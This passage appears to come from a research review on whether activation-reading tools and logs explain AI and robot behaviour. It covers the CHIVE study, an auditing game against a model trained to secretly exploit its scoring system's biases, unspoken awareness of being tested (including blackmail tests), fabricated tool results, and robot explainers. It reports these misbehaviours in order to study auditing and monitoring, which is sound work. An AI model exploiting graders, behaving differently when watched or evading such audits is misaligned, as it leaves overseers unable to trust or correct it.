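The timing matters because a feature that becomes active after the answer can't have caused it. An investigator who searched the whole transcript for deception features would have found some and could easily have accused the model of lying. The graph explains where 491 came from, but not why the model left the discrepancy out of its reply after apparently recognising it. The graph is also an estimate, and a stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reported 492.

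*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the activations were needed to think of this explanation. The researchers described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five hypotheses. In all 20 attempts, the first hypothesis was that the model had computed the answer itself. The researchers' description may have made the cause easier to guess, because they already knew it. Still, the activations seem to have helped here with choosing between explanations rather than suggesting a new one.

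### The CHIVE study

The main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, published in August 2026, tests whether activations help with that choice in general. The researchers assume that a good explanation of a behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find behaviours and test their causes.

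1. *Sample.* The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 per cent of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. *Investigate.* An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a classifier uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
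4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only well-supported investigations.

One investigation concerned a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user's program contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently misled it.

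The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They left out borderline cases by counting a claim as true only if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed the rate by at most 15. Renaming the inputs lowered the rate from 87 to 3 per cent, so the claim about that edit was true. After removing vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

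A predictor agent then read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one activation-reading tool, which was an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. They could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

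| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to overturn this result. When they varied the number of tool calls and the tokens per call, Opus 4.8's score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the transcript-only baseline. They also used another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the prompts and settings overnight. The result was the same with a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and with the full set of 4,433 original Gemma claims.

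### Why the tools did not help

Each claim attributes a behaviour to some feature of the prompt. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but lacked the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated this link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Reading the descriptions for every token, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised the figure to just 1.2 per cent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction changed the score by 0.001.

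The tools influenced the predictors' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 reversed its verdict on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a live video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and because xqc is one, the predictor attributed the lookup to Gemma recalling a celebrity. It lowered its estimated probability that the default value mattered from 0.56 to 0.32. But when the investigating agent changed the default, the behaviour disappeared.

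In another case the NLA helped. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of automatically generated code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned this idea but not the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor had estimated a 0.25 probability that Gemma would repeat the mistake when given only the snippet. With the descriptions, it raised this estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

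It is still unclear whether the activations lack causal information or the tools fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improved NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps made the judge more accurate, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what would have happened otherwise. But Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could detect a hint's influence, which suggests that the information is present, at least for planted hints. CHIVE also didn't test attribution graphs, which supplied the causal evidence in the 491 case.

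In a summary of their study, Karvonen and colleagues add two reservations. The first is that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and a model may more distinctly represent something like a plan to fool a grader. The second is that auditors often want to know what a model believed, not what it would have done after a different prompt. For example, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and collected cases in which it made up a result. The NLA's descriptions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". A log would show that the tool had failed, but not whether the model represented its own answer as fake.

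However, claims about belief often imply a claim about cause. If an auditor reports that a model thought a way around its permissions was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected those permissions had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most case studies in developers' safety reports omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the activations added.

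### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models. They showed each model its own transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, with the measured result as the correct answer. Opus 4.6 had investigated Qwen3-8B, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigated itself, so it could not have been learning only from a stronger investigator.

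Both models improved substantially, including on a task they were not trained on. In this task, a user describes a personal dispute, gives an opinion about who is at fault and asks for a verdict. The model is then asked whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. It did worse with hints in exam questions, where it wrongly answered yes 53 per cent of the time.

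The trained models never clearly outperformed an outside model. On new investigations, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models when the only edit was removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear in this broader task only with more training data.

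Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about prompt edits that were often wrong. This is a serious drawback for self-explanation, since a user normally wants the reason, not just a yes-or-no answer about one edit.

### A hidden motive

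Activations were more useful in an auditing game, in which an agent investigates a model that researchers have given a hidden motive. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits biases in its scoring system. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all such scoring systems, and then trained it to act on 47 of them.

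An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the target and use different sets of tools. To win, it had to show that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the target's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even with other tools for reading activations.

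The NLA's advantage depended on the conditions, and the agents usually lost even under the favourable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the first part, which contained the invented documents, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing. An NLA trained on a later layer of the model described particular biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but may have increased the NLA's measured advantage.

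Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain the difference from CHIVE. The target's conversations do not mention scoring biases, so a description that refers to them stands out. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is distinguishing it from everything else there. In the secret-word game, the secret word also stands out. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs named the secret at only 14 to 27 per cent of token positions across 12 models, so an auditor who reads only a few positions could miss it.

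Other methods may work better than NLAs when an auditor has the original model for comparison. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The NLAs detected it better than a method with no access to the model's internals, but not as well as the best methods for comparing two models.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

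A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually look for statements such as "this seems to be a test" in its written reasoning, but these can mislead because they may become less common even as models recognise tests more often. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in Anthropic's report, found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked directly, however, Opus 4.6 recognised a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent.

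Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test may prompt a suspicion it did not have before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6, and counted the response as showing awareness of being tested if any description referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and in 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate for real conversations on Claude's website was below 1 per cent.

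Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with being tested and fell when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the changes could be due to chance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these checks show some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That is weaker than showing that the model suspected a test. For instance, the researchers' grader counted a description that only noted SWE-bench's task format.

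The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, awareness appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's written responses. The NLA showed no sign of suspicion even at tokens next to an open statement of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model actually suspects it is being tested.

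In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models distinguished evaluation from deployment better than chance, although more than 93.9 per cent of the models' responses expressed no awareness. This evidence is also indirect, because activations can differ between two kinds of text without the model having concluded anything from the difference.

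A better test needs a label for each response. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, while keeping that recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten classifiers, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into likely words. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably.

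This result is discouraging, but it doesn't directly contradict the NLA findings, because Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. The symbol may also indicate something narrower than suspicion, as it seems mainly to have marked questions that look like exam questions. When the prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, § appeared in 99.7 per cent of replies to a multiple-choice exam, but in 5.0 per cent of replies to a set of harmful requests and 14.8 per cent of replies in real conversations.

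To test whether awareness of being tested causes changes in behaviour, Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern associated with testing in Opus 4.6. The model then mentioned tests less and cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests. Three other patterns and random controls had much smaller effects. In the blackmail test and two similar ones, misconduct stayed near zero whichever pattern the researchers suppressed. Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also consider this in real conversations.

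### Which grounding answers which question

| Question | Evidence from transcripts | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool return, and what did the model report? | Conclusive if the log is intact: 492 and 491 | Not needed |
| Where did a particular answer come from? | Several explanations may fit | An attribution graph supported one explanation in the 491 case |
| Would a different prompt have changed the behaviour? | Predictors scored 0.79 to 0.82; rerunning the prompt gives a direct answer | No improvement over the transcript |
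| Does the model have a hidden motive? | Agents rarely succeeded without training data | NLAs raised the win rate to 12–15 per cent, for one specially trained model |
| Did the model suspect a test without saying so? | Written reasoning can't show this; asking later may create the suspicion | Mixed: NLA rates moved as expected, but other tools failed on labelled responses |
| Did that suspicion change its behaviour? | Not tested | Suppressing one pattern had a moderate effect in some tests and almost none in others |

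## Systems that combine records with learned components

Many robots contain trained networks alongside a planner and a log, so their developers could use evidence from both records and learned internals. Several research groups have built explainers that draw on more than one source. The explanations depend heavily on how the sources are combined, often by a language model.

### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

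*HEXAR* gives a robot's components their own explainers and tests the system on problems with known causes. The system ran on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which worked as a home assistant.

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation log, with a list of typical problems as a guide |
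| Asking a person for help | A causal model looks for a change that would have led to a different outcome |
| Pizza recommender, a small trained classifier | A method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence on the recommendation |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance ran out of time |

When someone asks a question, a selector first checks the latest plan. If the plan was invalid or one of its steps failed, the selector sends the question to the explainer for the part that failed. If nothing failed, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

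The researchers set up 20 situations, most of them failures, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's way or inserting a faulty plan. They recorded each situation with three versions of the task and asked three questions about every recording, which gave 180 explanations. For comparison, they gave the same data to a single language model. They also tried running all five explainers on every question and having a language model merge the answers.

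| Method | Gave the true cause (%) | Included a false statement (%) | True cause and nothing false (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97 | 7 | 93 | 1.73 |
| One language model reads everything | 73 | 28 | 66 | 7.86 |
| All five explainers, merged | 92 | 32 | 67 | 10.05 |

The merged answers usually contained the true cause, but nearly a third also contained something false. In one case, the robot failed to bring coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave only this reason. The merged answer added that the plan was wrong because it left out the trip to the kitchen, but the plan was fine. Most errors in merged answers arose when the planner's explainer reported a fault that did not exist. The merging model was told only to select the relevant information, and a reported fault in the plan seems relevant to why the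 coffee wasn't delivered.

HEXAR avoided this problem by consulting one explainer, and it chose the right one in 179 of 180 cases. But each situation had only one relevant part, and the robot's status messages often identified it. The coffee robot's failure at the kitchen door is a harder case, because it began in the person detector, stopped the navigation and ended with the planner's decision to go home. HEXAR's general design allows the selector to choose several explainers for such a case, but their answers would then have to be merged, and merging introduced false statements in the test.

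Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations. They worked separately, did not know which method had produced each answer, and disagreed on only about 1 per cent of judgements. Outside judges would have been better, but these three knew the true cause, which left them little room for interpretation. A more important limitation is that all three methods used a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters. A stronger model might handle the full set of data much better.

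HEXAR does not read activations. Even LIME treats the pizza recommender as a closed box and uses only its inputs and outputs to work out which ingredients matter. In the coffee case, HEXAR could report that the robot had detected a person, but not that the object was actually a coat. Its developers suggest adding pictures with a box around whatever the robot detected, which would help here.

### Facts from an ontology, sentences from a language model

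An ontology is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, with rules for drawing conclusions. A robot can use one to store facts such as "run X has cost 0" and infer others, such as "run X had a lower cost than run Y". *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the system that cuts a 12-minute narrative to 55 seconds.

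In 18 recorded runs, a robot arm and a person inspected 12 computer storage drives for damage. For each run, a program computed the duration, the number of inspections, and the number of times the robot's trained defect detector was unsure and left a drive to the person. For each of these three measures, the program also found the shortest range that covered at least 68 per cent of the values, or 13 of the 18 runs. A run counted as typical only if all three of its values fell within these ranges. Another program then wrote a comparison for each of the 153 pairs of runs, and a language model shortened each one.

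In the paper's example, run X took 28.20 time units, with 12 inspections and no doubts, while run Y took 40.35, with 18 inspections and three doubts. The language model kept all six numbers. For the full set, the researchers relied on the similarity score, which only counts words and so can miss a reversed meaning. Swapping X and Y throughout would not change the score.

The explanations also leave out the reasons for the robot's behaviour. They compare two runs that differed because the researchers had changed the detector's confidence threshold and the person's sequence of actions, not because of any choice the robot made. The record shows how often the detector was unsure, but an operator could not use it to find out what made the detector unsure on a particular drive.

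*OntoPlan* (2026), which combines an ontology with language-model agents to plan a robot's tasks, shows another limitation. Its replies to impossible requests can be accurate but leave users with false beliefs. One user asked for a skateboard from a living room in a building that had no skateboard. The system replied that it had found none in the living rooms on that floor and asked where else to look, so the user could easily go on believing that the building had one. Another user wanted juice taken from the laundry room to the kitchen. The system replied that the juice was already in the kitchen but did not mention that the building had no laundry room.

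*Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu, 2026) grounds explanations for language-model planners in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) compares an assistive robot's replies with expected explanations, such as a missing object or an unmet precondition. One of its experiments tests whether the explanations require the robot's own model or only common sense. More evaluations should include this control, because a language model can often guess the right answer without that model.

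### A driving model trained on planners' traces

Developers can also use records to train a network. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving on the decision traces of rule-based planners instead of explanations written after the path is known.

A planner *p* receives the situation *x*, which consists of camera images, the car's recent movement and its route. It returns a path *y* and a trace *z* of the steps that led to it:

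(*y*, *z*) = *p*(*x*).

A program *A* removes technical details from the trace and turns the rest into text with four parts:

*r* = *A*(*z*) = [scene, constraint, candidates, decision].

The network then learns to write *r* followed by *y* when it is given *x*.

In one example, the car is travelling at 4.3 metres per second and a red light is 11.6 metres ahead. The planner calculates that it needs a gap of 12.9 metres, so it brakes gently, at 0.28 metres per second squared. It repeats the calculation every half second until the car has stopped. The concise version of the text gives the gap and the braking at each step. The detailed version also gives the reasoning and the resulting speed, and is about three times as long.

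Gao and colleagues used three planners. The first keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, the second also changes lanes, and the third generates several paths, discards the unsafe ones and scores the rest. They matched each of 59 types of scenario to the planner that handled it best in simulation. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and tested it on scenarios it had not seen. The error in the table is the average distance between the model's path and the planner's over three seconds. A path counts as a miss if its error exceeds a fixed limit.

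| Reasoning in the training data | Error, three cameras (m) | Misses, three cameras (%) | Error, eight cameras (m) | Misses, eight cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 8.30 | 0.54 | 10.13 |
| Concise | 0.28 | 6.90 | 0.27 | 6.50 |
| Detailed | 0.26 | 6.40 | 0.26 | 5.99 |

The target paths were the same in every row, so the text must account for the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the concise version. The tests ran only in simulation and compared predicted paths with the planner's, so they don't show how well a car would drive if it followed the model's paths.

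### Whether the network depends on its own text

Gao and colleagues state that their method ties reasoning to motion "by construction", which is true of the planner. The program compared 11.6 with 12.9 before it braked, so a text that reports this comparison is faithful for the same reason that the coffee robot's decision trace is.

The trained network contains no such rule. It has learned to write "11.6" from camera images, and then to produce a path from the images and the text together. It might derive the path from the text, or derive both from the images. The training data cannot show which it does, because the planner's text and path always agree.

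The red-light example gives some reason to expect that the network uses the text. The detailed version gives speeds of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.2 metres a second after the first three steps. In the half second after each step, the planner's path advances by 2.10, 1.91 and 1.60 metres, almost exactly each speed multiplied by half a second. A network that has already written the speeds could therefore get the path by multiplication. This might explain much of the fall in error, but nobody has tested it.

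An experiment with mazes shows that the fall in error is not conclusive. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on traces of A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A trace lists the cells that the algorithm examined and their costs, and a program can check every line. Some networks learned from correct traces, while others learned from traces that belonged to different mazes but were still followed by the correct final path.

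| Trace in the training data | Valid paths, mazes without loops (%) | Valid paths, cave-like mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

Training on the mismatched traces worked at least as well as training on the correct ones, so a network can improve greatly after training on a planner's traces even when their content has nothing to do with the problem. Training on correct traces also didn't guarantee that the network would produce correct ones. In the cave-like mazes, about one in five valid paths came after a trace that broke the algorithm's rules. After reinforcement learning, the network found valid paths more often, but more than half of those paths came after an invalid trace.

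These results do not prove that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. The check was also strict, since one wrong line made a whole trace invalid. Driving differs from solving mazes, and Gao and colleagues started with a model already trained on language, but Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned such a model on the mazes.

To test whether the text determines the path in Neuro-Symbolic Drive, researchers need to edit the text that the network writes. They could change the red light to green, replace the falling speeds with a steady 4.3 metres a second, and leave the images alone. If the network follows its text, the new path should advance by about 2.15 metres every half second. If the car still stops, the text did not determine the path. Gao and colleagues report no such test, and they measured only the paths. When Manalu and colleagues edited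 the reasoning of other driving models, the paths usually changed much less than they did with blank cameras, so Neuro-Symbolic Drive's path may not follow its text.

A positive result would also bring a risk. *VLADriveBench* (2026) points out that if a model's text affects how the car drives, mistakes in the text can too. A network that wrongly wrote "green light" might drive through a red one. A model whose text has little effect on its driving avoids this danger, but then the text is a poor explanation. *VLADriveBench* suggests detecting false statements before they reach the part that generates the path, or limiting how far the text can affect safety-critical decisions.

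### Activations as part of a robot's record

No robot system seems to answer people's questions by comparing its event log with its activations. Three systems come fairly close.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, connected OpenVLA to DIARC, a program that reasons with explicit facts. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. If *h* is the activation at some layer, a probe computes

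*ŷ* = σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned and σ converts each result to a value between 0 and 1. Each value corresponds to a statement such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the robot has grasped the bowl". The system rounds the values to true or false and stores the true statements among DIARC's beliefs. After a task, the user can move a slider to see the camera image and the statements at any moment. The result is a log of what the network appeared to represent.

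The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at most layers, but the test was easy. Apart from two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten simulated tasks, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. The probes also learned only from successful runs, with the actual state of the scene as the correct answer, so it is unclear what they would report when the network was wrong about the scene, which is when an investigator would most need them. For instance, the network might represent a grasp after the bowl had slipped. DIARC can look for contradictions among the statements, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and in a drawer, but answering users' questions remains a future aim.

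Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, compare activations with a clock. Their probe estimates what fraction of a task remains, and the system subtracts the fraction that should remain at that time:

score = estimated fraction − (1 − *t*/*μ*),

where *t* is the time so far and *μ* is the average duration of a successful run. If an errand normally takes 100 seconds, 0.4 of it should remain after 60 seconds. A probe reading of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is well behind. A randomly chosen failed run got a higher score than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, both in simulation and on real robots. Some of this may simply reflect the fact that failed runs tend to last longer. The score can warn an operator that something is wrong, but gives no reason.

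*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) uses language models to divide recorded runs into named stages, then checks new runs against those stages. The method can monitor any robot policy because it doesn't use the policy's internals.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests MIND, the closest system to a joint explanation, on three vision-language-action models. MIND uses recorded facts to name sparse autoencoder features. For example, it names a feature "gripper closing next" only if the gripper is about to close in at least 90 per cent of the moments when the feature is active. The name must also hold in runs that were not used to choose it.

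The researchers tested whether named features affect movement by forcing them on, one at a time, while a simulated robot worked. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 features moved the arm as their names predicted. In π0.5, forcing a feature on moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. The names in π0.5 still predict what the arm will do when the features aren't forced on, but it would be wrong to give such a feature as the cause of the movement.

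MIND explains a failure in three steps.

1. It gives each moment of a run a score, which is a weighted sum of measures of the named features' recent activity. A high score sets off an alarm.
2. It calculates how much each feature contributed to the alarm. A measure with weight *w* contributes *w*(*z* − *z̄*), where *z* is its current value and *z̄* its average in successful runs.
3. A language model turns the largest contributions and the times when each feature was active into a short note.

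Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not, the language model can write in the note that the network decided to close too early. It may mention only features on its list. If the feature for a grasp never became active, it must write that the network did not represent a grasp, which is a different claim from "the robot did not grasp the bowl".

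For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about matters such as grasping and movement agreed with the record of features. But the type of failure given in the notes was correct in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as with a simple rule applied to the same record. A note can therefore be accurate about which features were active and still be wrong about the failure. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these errors to the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of a task.

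On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the notes were right about three of eight failures. Most of the wrong notes described a lid that the robot had never grasped as grasped but not placed, because the features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the hand was empty. The researchers had used readings from joint sensors in the robot's hand to help label the runs. But MIND uses such records only to name features and train the alarm, and the language model that writes the note doesn't receive them. A note that also drew on the sensor log might have reported that the network represented a grasp while the hand was empty.

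## How to check a combined explanation

An explanation that combines several sources needs several kinds of check. The steps below come from research on business processes, robot safety, software agents and language models. Researchers have tried most of them separately, but nobody appears to have tested them all together on one robot.

Suppose the coffee robot tells its owner, "I must stay a metre away from people. I stopped at the kitchen doorway at 10:41 because my detector identified a person's outline in a coat. I waited a minute, went to the dining-room door, found it shut and came home. Without the coat, I would have brought the coffee." All the robot's test results in this section are invented.

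### One claim at a time

The checker begins by splitting the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own, and labels each by kind.

| Claim | Kind | Check | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I must stay a metre away from people." | Design | Compare the run with the specification | Business processes, simulated robots, software agents |
| "I stopped at 10:41", "I went to the dining-room door" and three others | Event | Look for matching log entries | Thousands of real programming sessions |
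| "My detector saw a person's outline in a coat." | Representation | Test the reading method on known cases | Language models, simulated robots |
| "Without the coat, I would have brought the coffee." | Cause | Replay the errand without the coat | Language and driving models; for a robot's internal parts, only a toy example |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses such a split for software agents and specifies the evidence each kind of claim must cite. A claim about order must cite two separate events. The verifier checks the cited entries to confirm that an agent called a tool, but searches every recorded call to confirm that it never did. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also distinguishes claims that a record can settle from those that require checking the actual result. The robot's log can establish that a sensor reported the dining-room door as shut, but not that the sensor was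 right.

A language model can do the splitting, but someone should check its work. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model extract planned steps from agents' prose, 33 of the 171 steps in a hand-checked sample were not in the text. The model also missed at least one clearly stated step in nine of the 50 passages.

Before reading any records, the checker then decides what would count as support or contradiction. Zhao and colleagues prove that the two are asymmetrical. One reliable record of the robot 40 centimetres from a person contradicts "I never came within a metre of anyone today". Supporting that claim requires evidence that would have revealed any breach, and the robot's own log can't provide it if the robot could have left entries out. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real agents.

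### Whether the run followed the design

The one-metre rule is in the manual. To check whether the robot followed it that morning, we can use conformance checking, which compares a recorded run with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists three main techniques, of which alignment is the easiest to follow by hand. In alignment, the checker pairs logged events with steps in the model. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) calls a matching pair a synchronous move, an event with no matching step a log move, and a step with no matching event a model move. The best alignment has the fewest log and model moves.

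| Step in the specification | Entry in the log | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a person | 10:41:08 stopped, person ahead | Synchronous |
| Look for another route | None | Model |
| Give up after 60 seconds | 10:42:08 errand timed out | Synchronous |
| Go home | 10:42:09 heading home | Synchronous |

The model move could mean that the robot never looked for another route, or that it did and the log didn't record it. Here the planner's decision trace shows that the robot did consider the dining room, so the log is missing that step. An alignment alone isn't always enough to distinguish these cases. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) therefore inserted both recording errors and real deviations into synthetic logs of a parcel service, and compared the interpretations that three alignment methods produced.

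Runtime verification checks the events of a single run against a formal property, either as they happen or afterwards from a recording. A property might be "whenever the detector reports a person, the robot stops", written as

G(person → F stop),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "then or later". As Elkoussy and Perez (2026) explain in *AgentLTL*, which applies such rules to software agents, a monitor can't declare a rule of this form broken until the run ends, because the required event might still come. A useful safety rule therefore needs a deadline, such as half a second.

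Someone also has to turn the manual's prose into such rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to do this for agents' instructions, which adds another source of error. For instance, "a metre away" could be measured from the robot's centre or from its outstretched arm.

Robot researchers have tried runtime verification on complete systems, though mostly in simulation. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) added a monitor to a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The monitor blocked driving commands unless the arm was in a safe position, and required no change to the robot's own software. The monitor in *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) checks that a rover's events fit its design model, then works out which outcomes the model still allows. After a high radiation reading, it determines that the rover can no longer complete its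 mission, even though the rover has not yet aborted it. A similar monitor could check a claim such as "I could no longer finish the errand", but only if we assume that the robot will keep following the model.

The coffee robot passes these checks even though nobody was in the doorway, because it stopped when its detector reported a person, as designed. Conformance shows that a robot followed its rules given its inputs, but not whether those inputs were correct.

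### What the answer gets wrong and leaves out

Event claims need two scores:

- precision = supported event claims / all event claims;
- omission = relevant events that the answer leaves out / all relevant events.

The robot's answer makes five event claims: it stopped, waited, went to the dining-room door, found it shut and came home. The log supports four of them, but the position record, which has an entry for every second, shows that the robot never drove to the dining room. The planner had only read the door sensor. Precision is therefore 80 per cent.

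Before reading the answer, an engineer listed six events relevant to the failure. The answer leaves out two of them, a camera restart at 10:40:50 and a low-light warning just after it, so omission is 2/6, or 33 per cent. Someone has to choose the relevant events first, because any short answer would score badly if omission were measured against everything in the log, as happened in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's programming sessions. The omitted restart matters because it suggests another possible cause, a dark image.

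The log can also be wrong about the robot's own actions. *BT-Agent* (2026) tests robot agents with planted faults, such as a report of success when the robot hasn't completed the action. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a similar fault in *SSCBench*, where a simulated airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Checking a claim of success therefore requires a separate observation of the result, such as the weight of the cup.

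He and colleagues report 44 runs in which an agent relied on a planted falsehood and evidence against it appeared at some stage. In 27 of these runs, the evidence came after the agent had first used the affected information, so it would be unfair to say that the agent had ignored it. Likewise, if the coffee robot says, "I ignored my laser scanner," the checker has to confirm that the scanner's reading arrived before the robot stopped.

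### How often the activation reader is wrong

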